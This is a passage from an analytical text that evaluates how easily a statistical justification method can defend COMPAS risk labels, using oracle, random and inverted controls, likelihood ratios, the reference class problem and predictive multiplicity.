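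Gu, Masotto and colleagues (2021), in *An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise*, tried to imitate human errors more closely by training a set of imperfect image classifiers and using their mistakes. They compared the classifiers' labels with labels that people had given to 10,000 pictures, on a scale where 0 means identical. At the lowest error rate tested, the classifiers' labels were 0.180 from the human ones. Labels with errors placed at random were 0.207 away, and labels with random errors that matched how often each category was mistaken for each other one were 0.196 away. Matching the proportions therefore helped a little, and taking account of each picture's difficulty helped more. The classifiers' labels were still only 13% closer than those with purely random errors, and the improvement shrank to 6% at the highest error rate.

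A tester can use the same idea to build a control whose errors fall on hard cases:

1. Train a varied set of simple models on other cases, and count how many of them get each test case wrong.
2. Start with the oracle's labels. Change as many "low-risk" labels to "high-risk" as the real system wrongly issued, and do the same in the other direction.
3. Choose which labels to change by chance, but give more weight to the cases that more models got wrong.

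The resulting classifier matches the real system's accuracy as well as its proportions. The tester should compare it with a version that makes the same number of each kind of error, but on randomly chosen cases. The ordinary random classifier makes more errors, so a comparison with it would not separate the effect of where the errors fall from the effect of how many there are.

Calling a case hard only if its estimated risk is close to the threshold leaves out misleading cases. If a defendant with an estimated risk of 5% reoffends, for example, nearly every system will have labelled that person low-risk, and the wrong label will be very easy to defend.

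If outcomes are on record, the tester can also count how many of the real system's errors the method justifies. This check needs no simulation and should always be part of the test, but an accurate system may make too few errors for a reliable estimate. The tester can simulate as many errors as needed, provided that the simulation's measure of difficulty is sound.

### The data randomisation test

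Research on explaining AI has a similar-sounding test. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model's prediction. For their data randomisation test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95% of those labels. On new images, this model did no better than chance. They compared its highlighted images with those of a model trained on the true labels. They argue that if someone assigned diagnoses to CT scans at random and the explanations stayed the same, the explanations could not have shown anything about how scans relate to diagnoses.

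Some popular methods failed the checks. Guided BackProp, for example, still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant when the model had learned from random labels. Its output looked much like that of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using any model or labels.

*Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications, classes this as a test of fidelity, or faithfulness. A good explanation method should give very different explanations for the two models. The random-classifier test shuffles the finished decisions instead of the training labels, involves no retraining, and does not test faithfulness.

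A method can do well on the data randomisation test and badly on the random classifier test. If a risk tool were retrained on shuffled outcomes, many of its labels would change, and Zhou and Joachims's method would cite different statistics to defend the new ones. Its justifications would therefore differ between the original and retrained tools, as the data randomisation test requires. Yet the method never examines how either tool works, and it can defend most random labels.

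Shuffling decisions is also much faster than data randomisation. It takes seconds once the tester knows which labels the method can justify. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2023) calls data randomisation extremely time-consuming, because a model learns random labels slowly and needs specially adjusted settings.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a check that takes less compute, which randomises the model's internal parameters instead of its training labels. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results of this check depend on the task, and that guided backpropagation passed on tasks designed to control for this. Defence rates depend on the cases in much the same way, so a method that does well on bail decisions still needs testing on loans.

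*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) uses a control closer to the random classifier. Sparse autoencoders are tools that break a neural network's internal activity into features that people can interpret. The researchers fixed parts of these tools at random values and ran the usual evaluations. The partly random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for using the features to edit the network's behaviour, while fully trained versions scored 0.90 and 0.72. The researchers conclude that the usual scores are not enough to show that a sparse autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

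## Running the justification method on every classifier: the COMPAS study

Zhou and Joachims imagine a court that labels defendants with a risk tool, must give each defendant a reason for the label, and wants to defend every label. They start with the situation that suits the court best, in which each defendant sees only their own reason and can only check it against public records.

### What counts as a justification

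A justification has to be simple, verifiable and relevant. It is simple if it mentions at most two features in one run of the experiment, or at most three in another. Features are recorded facts, such as the number of prior convictions. A justification is verifiable if the defendant can confirm it from past public records. It is relevant if the features it mentions are true of the defendant and its conclusion agrees with the label. Zhou and Joachims assume that a justification that meets all three requirements will satisfy the person who receives it.

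Every justification follows the same template, which compares people who share certain features with the defendant to the whole group in the data. The court can justify a high-risk label if those people were significantly more likely to reoffend, and a low-risk label if they were significantly less likely. One sample justification is that people charged with a felony who have two juvenile felony convictions are significantly less likely to reoffend. This sounds backwards, but the court could use it to defend a low-risk label if the records supported it, because the template doesn't require a plausible reason for the figures.

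The method may use six features:

- the number of juvenile felony convictions
- the number of juvenile misdemeanour convictions (for less serious crimes)
- the number of other juvenile convictions
- the total number of prior convictions
- the degree of the current charge, such as felony or misdemeanour
- the description of the current charge

The method may not use age, sex or race, because it would be visibly unethical or illegal for a court to cite them. Values must match exactly, so for a defendant with three prior convictions, the method can cite the group with three but not a group with "three or more".

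### How the method searches for one

Of the 6,172 people left after filtering, Zhou and Joachims put 4,937 (80%) in a reference set and the other 1,235 in a test set. The method takes its reoffending rates from the reference set and defends labels given to people in the test set, so a defendant's own outcome never contributes to the statistic that justifies the label. For each person in the test set, the search goes as follows:

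1. List every group the defendant belongs to that one or two features can define.
2. Find the members of each group in the reference set and calculate how many of them reoffended.
3. Test whether that rate differs significantly from the rate in the whole reference set.
4. Record whether at least one group supports "high-risk" and whether at least one supports "low-risk".

The test in step 3 uses 95% Clopper-Pearson intervals. Each is a range of underlying rates that fit the observed count, and is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, even for small groups. A difference counts as significant if the group's interval does not overlap the interval for the whole reference set.

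If 45.5% of the reference set reoffended, as in the full sample of 6,172, its interval runs from about 44.1% to 46.9%. A group of 100 people then supports "high-risk" if at least 58 of them reoffended, and "low-risk" if at most 33 did. A group of 2,000 needs a rate of only about 49% for "high-risk" or 42% for "low-risk", so a large group can supply a "significant" reason while hardly differing from the average. A group of five is enough to support "high-risk" if all of them reoffended.

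For a single group, the test is fairly strict. A group of 100 whose true rate was exactly average would pass less than 2% of the time. But the method tests many groups, and the more it tests, the more will pass by luck. Statisticians normally correct for this by demanding stronger evidence from each test. Zhou and Joachims deliberately leave the correction out, writing that they "abuse the multiple comparisons problem", because the defendant sees only one statistic. Anyone who checks that statistic will find it significant and can't know how many other groups the court tried first.

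### Results

Zhou and Joachims counted how many labels they could defend with this search, using up to two features, for COMPAS and for the three artificial classifiers.

| Decision system | Two-sided cases | One-sided cases, label defended | One-sided cases, label not defended | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (COMPAS) | 846 | 284 | 105 | 91.49% |
| Race-sorted | 846 | 243 | 146 | 88.17% |
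| Oracle | 846 | 286 | 103 | 91.65% |
| Matched random | 846 | 182 | 207 | 83.23% |

The method found a justification for at least one label in every case. In 846 of the 1,235 cases, or 68.5%, it found justifications for both labels. This number is the same in every row because it depends only on the defendants' features and the reference set. A court could have given each of these 846 defendants either label and justified its choice.

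All the differences between the systems therefore come from the other 389 cases. In those cases, the method could justify 286 of the oracle's labels and 284 of COMPAS's, although COMPAS is wrong about roughly a third of defendants. It could justify slightly fewer than half of the random classifier's labels.

The method defended 243 of the race-sorted classifier's labels, which is better than chance, even though it could not mention race. This is probably because race is correlated with the recorded outcomes. In ProPublica's two-year data, 51% of black defendants reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants, so a classifier that labels black defendants high-risk first will agree with the records more often than a random one. Criminal history predicts the same records, so the method can often cite someone's convictions to support a label that was determined by race alone.

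The workshop version of the study includes a chart of 20 cases, ten that COMPAS labelled low-risk and ten high-risk. For each defendant, Zhou and Joachims plotted the reoffending rate behind every available justification. Most of the 20 had some rates well above the average and others well below it, so the method could choose from several reasons on each side.

Allowing a third feature made almost no difference. The number of two-sided cases rose from 846 to 850, and the defence rates became 91.57% for the original system, 88.34% for the race-sorted classifier, 91.74% for the oracle and 83.48% for the random classifier. Zhou and Joachims explain that a third feature gives the method more groups to try, but the groups are smaller and fewer of them reach significance.

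### How much luck can explain

Zhou and Joachims attribute the method's success to repeated testing. Each defendant belongs to six groups defined by one feature and 15 defined by two, for a total of 21. Another 20 groups defined by three features bring the total to 41.

Suppose that none of the features had anything to do with reoffending, so that every significant difference was luck. An ordinary test at the 5% level would still find 2.5% of groups significantly high and 2.5% significantly low. If a defendant's *k* groups were independent of each other, the chance of finding at least one of each kind would be

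1 − 2 × 0.975^*k* + 0.95^*k*.

Here 0.975^*k* is the chance that no group comes out high, and also the chance that none comes out low. Subtracting both removes the defendants with neither kind of group twice, so the last term adds them back once. The result is 17% for 21 groups and 41% for 41 groups. In the study, the share of two-sided cases was far higher than luck alone would produce, and it barely rose, from 68.5% with 21 groups to 68.8% with 41.

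The second of these facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because testing the extra groups increased the chance of a significant result by luck less than the formula implies. Many groups with three features are too small to reach significance, and others nearly duplicate groups already tested. For example, most adult defendants presumably have no juvenile felonies, so adding "no juvenile felonies" to a pair of features removes few people.

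A true statistic could also support one label while a chance finding supports the other. There is a limit to how often this can happen, even if the groups are not independent. A group whose true rate is below average will come out significantly high at most about 2.5% of the time, and the same goes for an above-average group coming out low. Each defendant belongs to 21 groups, so on average no more than 21 × 2.5%, or 52.5%, of defendants should have any such false finding. Since 68.5% of cases were two-sided, true statistics probably supported both labels for at least 16% of defendants.

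The real figure is probably much higher, because the study's test is stricter than this calculation assumes. For a group of 100 people with an average true rate, the chance of a false result on a given side is about 0.8%. If that applied to all 21 groups, the limit would fall from 52.5% to 17%. Some uncertainty remains because these are averages over many possible datasets. In any one dataset, a single false result about a large group could affect hundreds of defendants, though the test is strictest for large groups.

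### One person, several true rates

Other research on the same data confirms that some of the differences are real. Zhang and Neill (2016), in *Identifying Significant Predictive Bias in Classifiers*, searched the sample of 6,172 for groups whose risk COMPAS misjudged, and did correct for the number of groups they searched. The reoffending rate was 29% among the 2,085 people with no prior convictions and 72% among the 1,215 with more than five. The method can cite only the first of these groups. Its rate is 16 points below the average, and in a group that large, such a gap is not luck. So about a third of defendants have at least one true statistic in their favour. They become two-sided cases if any of their other groups has a significantly high rate.

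An invented example shows how this happens without any luck. Suppose 1,000 defendants reoffend at the following rates, which are the true rates for people of each kind.

| | No prior convictions | Prior convictions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misdemeanour charge | 60 of 300 (20%) | 50 of 100 (50%) | 110 of 400 (28%) |
| Felony charge | 80 of 200 (40%) | 260 of 400 (65%) | 340 of 600 (57%) |
| Total | 140 of 500 (28%) | 310 of 500 (62%) | 450 of 1,000 (45%) |

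Of the 1,000 people, 200 have no prior convictions and face a felony charge. A court can defend labelling them "low-risk" by pointing out that people with no prior convictions reoffend at a rate of 28%, or "high-risk" by pointing out that people charged with felonies reoffend at a rate of 57%. Both statements are true, and both rates differ significantly from the average of 45%. People with both features reoffend at a rate of 40%, which is not significantly different from the average, so the more specific statistic supports neither label. A court can also defend either label for the 100 people with prior convictions and a misdemeanour charge, and the more specific statistic again supports neither. With only two features, 300 of the 1,000 cases are two-sided, and in each of them the court defends its label by leaving out a relevant fact.

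Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A reference class is the group whose rate someone uses to estimate the chance of a single event. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, traces the problem to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach and applies it to risk scores. Each person belongs to many groups, and different groups suggest different probabilities. Hu argues that it is a fallacy to treat a group's rate as evidence about a person merely because the person belongs to the group. One also needs a reason for choosing that group over the others, and the COMPAS template doesn't include one.

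Using the group that shares everything known about the person does not solve this problem, because that group has too few members to give a reliable rate. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) gives the example of a life insurer who wants to know the chance that Alice will die within a year. The insurer could look at women of her age with her blood pressure, and could add her weight, job, marital status and vaccinations. Each addition makes the group more like Alice but also smaller, so the insurer has to stop somewhere, and different stopping points give different answers.

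The problem also affects people who don't want to mislead anyone. *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (2010) reports that valid medical prediction methods can give very different risks for the same patient when they use different risk factors. *On Individual Risk* (2014) discusses whether a group's rate can count as one person's risk, since the rate depends on which background facts are chosen. An honest court could therefore still find true statistics on both sides of many cases.

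Some researchers think the problem is manageable. Roth and colleagues prove that two people who share the same data can't keep disagreeing about the risks of many individuals. Wherever their models differ substantially, they can find a large group for which the models predict different average outcomes. The group's actual average shows that at least one model is wrong, and they correct that model. Each correction makes a model more accurate, and after a limited number of rounds the two models agree about nearly everyone. In the invented example, one model might use only prior convictions and the other only the charge. For the 200 people with no prior convictions and a felony charge, the first predicts 28% and the second 57%. The recorded rate is 40%, so both models have to change.

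*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) goes further and argues that the reference class problem isn't really a problem. Different prediction methods can be calibrated on different sets of people, meaning their predicted probabilities match the actual rates in those sets. A user can choose a method that promises calibration on the sets that matter to them.

Both replies are reasonable for someone who wants to make predictions, but neither helps a defendant in the COMPAS study. A forecaster commits to a model, and later outcomes can show that the model was wrong. The justification method picks a reference class to justify a label that has already been assigned, and it reports only a group's rate, not the defendant's own risk. In the invented example, a defendant who checked either statistic would find it correct.

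### What a corrected rerun would settle

If most of the two-sided cases arose by chance from repeated testing, stricter statistics would remove them. They would not solve the reference class problem, because when the groups' true rates conflict, a court could use sound statistics to defend either label. Zhou and Joachims published their source code, so anyone can find out which problem matters more by rerunning the search with a correction for repeated testing, preferably on data without the surplus reoffenders.

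The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. For the 21 groups of one defendant, the 95% intervals would become intervals of about 99.8%. A group in which everyone reoffended would then need ten members instead of five to support "high-risk", while the statistic about people with no prior convictions would still pass easily. A tester could also correct for every group in the search, which would be much stricter because the groups of 1,235 defendants include many different charges.

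*Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023), which searches the COMPAS data for biases against subgroups, warns that Bonferroni's correction greatly reduces the chance of detecting real differences. If the number of two-sided cases fell after such a correction, some of the fall would come from rejecting true statistics. The paper instead randomly reassigns people's membership of the group under study, repeats the entire search on each shuffled dataset, and accepts a result from the real data only if it is stronger than the best result in 95% of the shuffled datasets.

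The same idea would work here with the recorded outcomes. The tester would shuffle the outcomes among the people in the reference set, breaking any link between features and reoffending, and then rerun the full search. The average number of two-sided cases over many shuffles would estimate how many the method produces by chance alone. The strongest results from the shuffled data would also provide a threshold for the real search, one that accounts for overlapping groups.

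Another check is to divide the reference set in half, look for significant groups in one half, and keep only those that differ in the same direction in the other. When Zhang and Neill held back half of their data, the predictions for the groups they found still erred in the same direction, but by smaller amounts. A similar result for the COMPAS justifications would mean that their statistics were mostly right in direction but exaggerated in size.

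The tester should recalculate the defence rates of all four systems after each correction. Weak statistics could disappear from the one-sided cases too, which might leave some defendants with no justification for either label. If the corrected method still defended most of the oracle's labels but far fewer of the random ones, that would mean repeated testing had caused much of the original weakness. If both rates fell by about the same amount, the correction would have made justifications rarer without making them better evidence.

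### Limits of the study

The results come from one county's records, one division into reference and test sets, and six features. Zhou and Joachims expect that the method could justify a larger share of decisions on a dataset with more features, but they did not test this. Going from combinations of two features to combinations of three didn't test it either, since both used the same six features.

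The template is also very simple. Zhou and Joachims acknowledge that it is not a state-of-the-art way to explain decisions, but argue that defendants who don't know how a court produces its reasons may not notice the difference. This is a fair point about the danger to defendants, but the 68.5% figure is specific to this template. A template that required a large difference from the average, or a group that shared more of the defendant's features, might produce far fewer two-sided cases.

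Finally, no defendants took part in the study. The defence rates count sentences that meet the three requirements, and Zhou and Joachims assume that such sentences satisfy the defendants who receive them. Some defendants would reject a reason that sounded backwards, like the one about juvenile felonies, even if the figures were right. Others might accept a reason without checking it, so the court could satisfy them with a false statistic.

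## Reading the defence rates: what equal defence means

The counts published in the COMPAS study allow a rough estimate of how much more likely a label is to be correct once the court has given a reason for it. A defendant cannot learn this from the defence rates. The calculations below use Zhou and Joachims's counts for justifications with up to two features, but they did not make these calculations themselves.

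### Setting the two-sided cases aside

When a method finds at least one justification in every case, as it did in the study, a system's defence rate has two parts:

*D* = *T* + (1 − *T*) × *a*.

Here *T* is the share of two-sided cases, and *a* is the share of one-sided cases in which the system's label agrees with the only available justification. In the study, *T* is 846 out of 1,235, or 68.5%. COMPAS's label agrees with the only available justification in 284 of the 389 one-sided cases, or 73.0%, so its defence rate is 68.5% + 31.5% × 0.730, or 91.5%.

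| Decision system | Agreement in the one-sided cases | Defence rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original (COMPAS) | 73.0% | 91.5% |
| Race-sorted | 62.5% | 88.2% |
| Oracle | 73.5% | 91.7% |
| Matched random | 46.8% | 83.2% |

Without the 68.5 points that every system gets from the two-sided cases, the differences are much larger, and the oracle is almost 27 points ahead of the random classifier.

Agreement with the available justification is different from accuracy. The oracle labels all 389 people correctly, but the only available justification supports its label for just 286 of them. For the other 103, the method can defend only the wrong label.

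### Adding a classifier that is always wrong

The random classifier is an awkward comparison because about half of its labels are correct. An inverted oracle, which reverses all of the oracle's labels, shows how often the method defends wrong decisions. The tester can calculate this rate without running the method again. The method can defend the inverted oracle's labels in all 846 two-sided cases and in the 103 one-sided cases where the only justification supports the wrong label, for a total of 949 cases, or 76.8%.

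The method's discriminating power is the difference between its defence rates for correct and wrong decisions, which is 14.8 percentage points here, or 183 of the 1,235 cases.

The gap between the oracle and the random classifier is smaller, at 8.4 points. If the random classifier is right 50.5% of the time, its expected defence rate is 0.505 × 91.7% + 0.495 × 76.8%, or 84.3%. The study's figure of 83.2% comes from a single random draw and is well within the expected variation.

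### How much a justification should change someone's mind

Doctors face a similar question when a test comes back positive. *Likelihood ratios* (Parikh, Parikh and colleagues, 2009) shows eye doctors how to answer it. The doctor starts with the odds, before the test, that the patient has the disease, and multiplies them by the test's likelihood ratio to get the odds after a positive result. The likelihood ratio is how often sick people test positive divided by how often healthy people do.

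For the COMPAS justifications, the likelihood ratio is the defence rate of correct decisions divided by that of wrong ones, 1,132/949, or about 1.19. Lin and colleagues measured COMPAS's accuracy at 65% on the Broward County data, so before hearing any reason, a defendant should put the odds that the label is correct at 65 to 35, or 1.86. Multiplying by 1.19 gives odds of 2.22, or a 69% probability that the label is correct.

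The same result in whole numbers, for 1,000 decisions:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method finds a justification | 596 | 269 | 865 | 69% |
| Method finds none | 54 | 81 | 135 | 40% |
| All decisions | 650 | 350 | 1,000 | 65% |

Learning that the court has a justification therefore raises the chance that its label is correct by only four points, while learning that it has none lowers the chance by 25 points. The method fails to defend 103 of the oracle's labels and 286 of the inverted oracle's, so the likelihood ratio for a missing justification is 103/286, or about 0.36. *Logistic regression and other statistical tools in diagnostic biomarker studies* gives a rough scale on which a ratio between 1 and 2 is a minimal increase in likelihood and one between 0.2 and 0.5 is a small decrease.

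Defendants would learn more if they could make the court run the same search for the opposite label. If the method can defend both labels, the chance that the court's label is correct stays at 65%. If it can defend only the court's label, the likelihood ratio is 286/103, or 2.78, and the chance rises to 84%. A defendant who hears only the court's reason can't tell which of these cases applies, and the 69% figure is an average over both.

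### If the errors are not spread evenly

These calculations assume that a system's errors are spread evenly over the cases, so that its correct labels are as easy to defend as the oracle's and its wrong labels as easy as the inverted oracle's. COMPAS's errors are not spread evenly. Given COMPAS's accuracy of 65%, the method should have defended about 1,068 of its labels, but it defended 1,130, far more than chance would explain. COMPAS's errors probably fall on cases that the method also gets wrong, since criminal history influences both COMPAS and the method.

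The published counts still give a range for the share of defended labels that are correct. If COMPAS is right in 65% of the test cases, about 803 of its 1,235 labels are correct. The method failed to defend 105 of its labels. A correct label can lack a justification only in the 103 cases where the method can defend only the wrong label, so at most 103 of these 105 are correct. That leaves between 700 and 803 correct labels among the 1,130 defended labels, or between 62% and 71%.

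So however COMPAS's errors are divided between defended and undefended labels, having a justification moves the chance that a label is correct only a few points from 65%, and might lower it. The result for missing justifications is much less certain, because between 0% and 98% of the 105 undefended labels could be correct, and the figure of 40% depends entirely on the assumption. Anyone with the study's code and data could replace these limits with exact figures by counting how many of COMPAS's correct and wrong labels the method defends.

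### Patterns in the two controls' defence rates

Other methods will produce other combinations of rates. The table shows four invented methods, each applied to 100 cases. In these examples, half of the random classifier's labels are correct, errors are spread evenly, and the real system is right 65% of the time.

| | Permissive | Strict but uninformative | Strict and selective | Nearly ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
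| Can defend both labels | 85 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Can defend only the correct label | 9 | 15 | 18 | 87 |
| Can defend only the wrong label | 5 | 13 | 2 | 3 |
| Can defend neither | 1 | 67 | 78 | 7 |
| Oracle's defence rate | 94% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Random classifier's defence rate | 92% | 19% | 12% | 48% |
| Inverted oracle's defence rate | 90% | 18% | 4% | 6% |
| Chance that a defended label is correct | 66% | 67% | 90% | 97% |

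The permissive method defends almost every decision, and its justifications are close to worthless as evidence. The defence rates alone don't show whether this is because its requirements are too loose or because most of the cases have real considerations on both sides.

Low rates for both controls are harder to interpret. The two strict methods each defend 20% of the oracle's labels, but the uninformative one defends wrong labels almost as often, while the selective one rarely does. A strict method therefore doesn't always provide good evidence. With the selective method, the oracle's rate is only eight points above the random classifier's, about the same gap as in the COMPAS study. Yet a justification from the selective method raises the chance that a label is correct from 65% to 90%, while one from the study's method raises it only to 69%. A tester who looked only at the gap between the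 controls would think these two methods equally good, but the likelihood ratio is 5 for the selective method and 1.19 for the study's.

The selective method leaves 80% of correct decisions without a justification, which is a serious drawback. A missing justification is only weak evidence that a label is wrong, since it lowers the chance that the label is correct from 65% to 61%. A court that must give every defendant a reason could not use this method.

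The nearly ideal method has a high defence rate for the oracle and a much lower one for the random classifier. Its rate of 48% for random labels is close to the share of those labels that are correct by luck, so it could hardly be lower. A missing justification is also informative, because it lowers the chance that the label is correct to 16%.

A tester should also compare the real system with both controls. Suppose a method defends 90% of the oracle's labels but only 48% of the real system's, the same rate as for random labels. Either the system is making poor decisions or it relies on good evidence that the method can't cite, such as a psychologist's interview. Checking the system's accuracy would help show which is true.

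### When the real system does as well as the oracle

In the COMPAS study, the real system's defence rate is within two cases of the oracle's, even though COMPAS is much less accurate than a perfect predictor. Lin and colleagues found it no more accurate than their own logistic regression, a standard statistical model, which used only a few facts about each defendant and was right 68% of the time.

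The two defence rates match because COMPAS and the oracle agree with the only available justification about equally often, though not necessarily for the same people. COMPAS goes against it in 105 of the one-sided cases and the oracle in 103. If the oracle's 103 cases are all among COMPAS's 105, COMPAS differs from the oracle, and is therefore wrong, in only two one-sided cases. If none are the same, it is wrong in 208, more than half of the one-sided cases. In the 846 two-sided cases, whether COMPAS is right or wrong has no effect on its defence rate. The published counts are therefore consistent with any accuracy from 15% to 99.8%.

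Estimating accuracy from defence rates gives absurd results. If we treat the inverted oracle's defence rate as 0% accuracy and the oracle's as 100%, and interpolate linearly, COMPAS comes out as 99% accurate and the race-sorted classifier as 77%. But the race-sorted classifier is probably right only slightly more than half the time, since race is a weak guide to reoffending in these data.

A better explanation of COMPAS's high defence rate is that its labels and the justifications reflect much the same information. Dressel and Farid found that a simple formula using only age and the number of previous convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS. Of these two, the justification method can cite only previous convictions. Someone with a long record is therefore likely to get both a high-risk label from COMPAS and a statistic that supports it, whether or not they go on to reoffend.

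### Why the oracle is not a ceiling

A classifier can have a higher defence rate than the oracle. In the COMPAS study, such a classifier would give each person in the 389 one-sided cases the only label that the method can defend, and give everyone else either label. The method would defend 100% of these labels, but the classifier would be wrong about 103 of the one-sided cases (26.5%) and could be wrong about every two-sided case too.

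In the workshop version, Zhou and Joachims refer to comparing a system with upper and lower bounds for its defence rate. The oracle and the random classifier are useful reference points, but the true bounds in the study are 100% and 68.5%. A classifier reaches the lower bound if it decides against the only available justification in every one-sided case.

A system with a higher defence rate than the oracle must be making mistakes. Each percentage point above the oracle's rate means at least one wrong but defended decision per 100 cases. Suppose that 70 of 100 cases are two-sided, with a justification available for either label, and that the oracle's label matches the only available justification in 22 of the other 30. The oracle's defence rate is then 92%. A real system whose label matches in 28 of the 30 has a rate of 98%. In at least six of those 28 cases, its label is defended but differs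 from the oracle's, so it is wrong.

Some of the oracle's labels go against the evidence in the files, so a system that follows the evidence can have a higher defence rate than the oracle. A higher rate therefore does not necessarily count against the system.

Less innocently, the system might choose its decisions because they are easy to defend. A court that knew people would judge it by its defence rate could raise the rate this way without predicting reoffending any better. In the workshop version, Zhou and Joachims similarly warn that a system whose justifications score higher for faithfulness to its decisions may perform worse overall or be over-fitted to the justification method. To tell which kind of system they have, testers should compare its accuracy with that of the best available model. A court that follows the evidence should come close to that model's accuracy, but one that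 only looks for labels it can defend need not do so in the two-sided cases.

### Does equal defence make justifications worthless?

If a method defends correct and wrong decisions at the same rate, its likelihood ratio is 1, and the existence of a justification is no evidence that a decision is correct. Such justifications may still be worth giving, partly because the rates are averages and partly because justifications have other uses.

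A method that defends correct and wrong decisions at the same overall rate may not do so for each label. Suppose it defends 90% of correct high-risk labels and 70% of wrong ones, but 70% of correct low-risk labels and 90% of wrong ones. If each label makes up half of the correct decisions and half of the wrong ones, the method defends 80% of each group. Yet a justification for a high-risk label is weak evidence that the label is correct, and a justification for a low-risk label is weak evidence that it is wrong. The tester should calculate a likelihood ratio for each label before declaring a method uninformative.

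Even when the two rates are nearly equal, the method can also be very informative in a small group of cases. If a method can defend both labels in 94 of 100 cases and only the correct one in the other six, it defends 100% of correct labels and 94% of wrong ones. Finding a justification then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.06 in favour of the label being correct, but failing to find one proves that the label is wrong.

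The count also leaves out how strong each justification is. Parikh and colleagues similarly criticize medical tests that divide results into positive and negative, although diseases vary in severity. In the COMPAS study, where the average reoffending rate is about 45%, a group's rate of 80% and a large group's rate of 49% both support a high-risk label. A tester could sort the justifications by how far the group's rate is from the average and calculate a likelihood ratio for each level. The stronger justifications might be much better evidence, even if the overall ratio is close to 1.

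Zhou and Joachims consider explanations from decision-makers unreliable for auditing a system, but think they could still help people understand what to change to get a different decision. Reasons can also help people appeal. If a court cites two juvenile felony convictions that a defendant doesn't have, the defendant can get the record corrected, even if the court could have defended the opposite label just as easily, because the appeal is about whether the facts are right.

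A defendant could also use the court's search method to challenge its label. In the 846 two-sided cases, the search would find a statistic that supports the opposite label and meets the same requirements as the court's. In 105 other cases, it would find statistics only for the opposite label. So the court can defend 91.5% of its labels, but defendants could challenge 77% of all labels (951) with reasons that are just as simple and verifiable.

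Such a challenge would show that the court's reason isn't conclusive, but it is weak evidence that the label is wrong. If errors are spread evenly, the method can find a statistic against 76.8% of correct labels and 91.7% of wrong ones. Finding one lowers the chance that the label is correct from 65% to about 61%. A judge who accepted every appeal of this kind would overturn many correct decisions.

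In *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019) propose telling people when another decision was nearly as well supported. They consider a loan applicant who receives an explanation for a refusal when an equally good model would have approved the loan. They argue that reporting the disagreement would guard against unwarranted rationalisation of the model's decision and help the applicant contest it. For two-sided cases, the equivalent would be to give the person the best justification for each decision, so that reasons selected for one side would not look conclusive.

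### When both decisions are reasonable

A defender of the court might reply that being able to justify either decision in a close case is acceptable, since both may be reasonable. This objection is serious and draws support from a long debate in philosophy. Smith (2023), in *Permissivism*, describes a jury that has heard weeks of complicated evidence. Permissivists hold that two jurors can sometimes reach incompatible opinions from the same evidence and both be rational. Impermissivists hold that any body of evidence supports exactly one rational opinion on a given question.

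One argument for permissivism is that impermissivism demands too much precision. Suppose the evidence is mixed, so it is rational to suspend judgment, and then small pieces of evidence for one side arrive one by one. Impermissivists have to say that a single piece makes the difference between having to suspend judgment and having to believe, which is hard to accept. Another argument, which Smith attributes to Thomas Kelly, is that there may be no uniquely rational balance between the aims of believing truths and avoiding errors. Someone who cares more about avoiding errors will wait for more evidence.

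Intuitions about juries are weaker support than they seem. Smith reports Nathan Ballantyne's suggestion that when we call both jurors reasonable, we may only mean that they are generally reasonable people, which doesn't show that both have judged this case rationally.

Even if permissivism is right, the usual version of it doesn't help the court much. Most permissivists think that different people can rationally approach evidence in different ways, but that each person's approach, together with the evidence, determines one rational opinion. On this view, a cautious judge and a lenient one could reasonably give the same defendant different labels. But the justification method in the COMPAS study serves one court and defends whichever label that court has already issued. The court would need the more controversial view that incompatible opinions can be rational for the same person with the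 same evidence. It could instead commit to one approach, for example by stating the level of risk at which it calls someone high-risk, but then it couldn't defend both labels for most defendants.

The reply also works only for cases that are close. One way to estimate how many cases are close is to train many models and see how often they disagree. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (Cooper, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports results from 101 models of the same type, trained on different random samples of the COMPAS data. For each person, the researchers calculated self-consistency, the probability that two of the models give the same label. A value of 1 means all the models agree, and about 0.5 means they are evenly split. Nearly a quarter of people had a value of about 0.5, which makes their labels essentially arbitrary. About half had a value below 0.7, meaning that at least 18% of the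 models disagreed with the majority.

Marx and colleagues used a broader definition. They looked at every linear model whose error rate was within one percentage point of the best one's, and counted a person as affected if any of these models changed their label. On COMPAS data about arrests for any crime, 44% of people were affected, although switching to any single competing model changed at most 17% of the labels.

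Both estimates are well below the 68.5% of cases in which the justification method can defend either label. Even if all of Marx and colleagues' 44% were two-sided cases, about 24% of defendants would be two-sided even though all the near-best linear models gave them the same label. The comparison is rough because the studies prepared the data differently and Marx and colleagues' models could use age and sex. Agreement between models also doesn't prove that a case is clear. If people with a certain file have a 55% risk of reoffending, every good model trained on enough data will label them high-risk, though the opposite label would be only slightly less reasonable. Still, the method can probably defend both labels in many cases that aren't close.

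The number of close cases also depends on the tool. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) studied RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. Singh and Castillo built 78 simple scoring models with similar accuracy and applied them to 1,881 people released in 2019. Two models chosen at random gave the same label to a random person 91% of the time, and all 78 agreed on nearly 70% of people. The disagreements mostly involved people with scores close to the cutoff. Singh and Castillo suggest that agreement may have been higher than in earlier COMPAS research because they required every model to weight risk factors in a sensible direction and to have similar error rates across groups.

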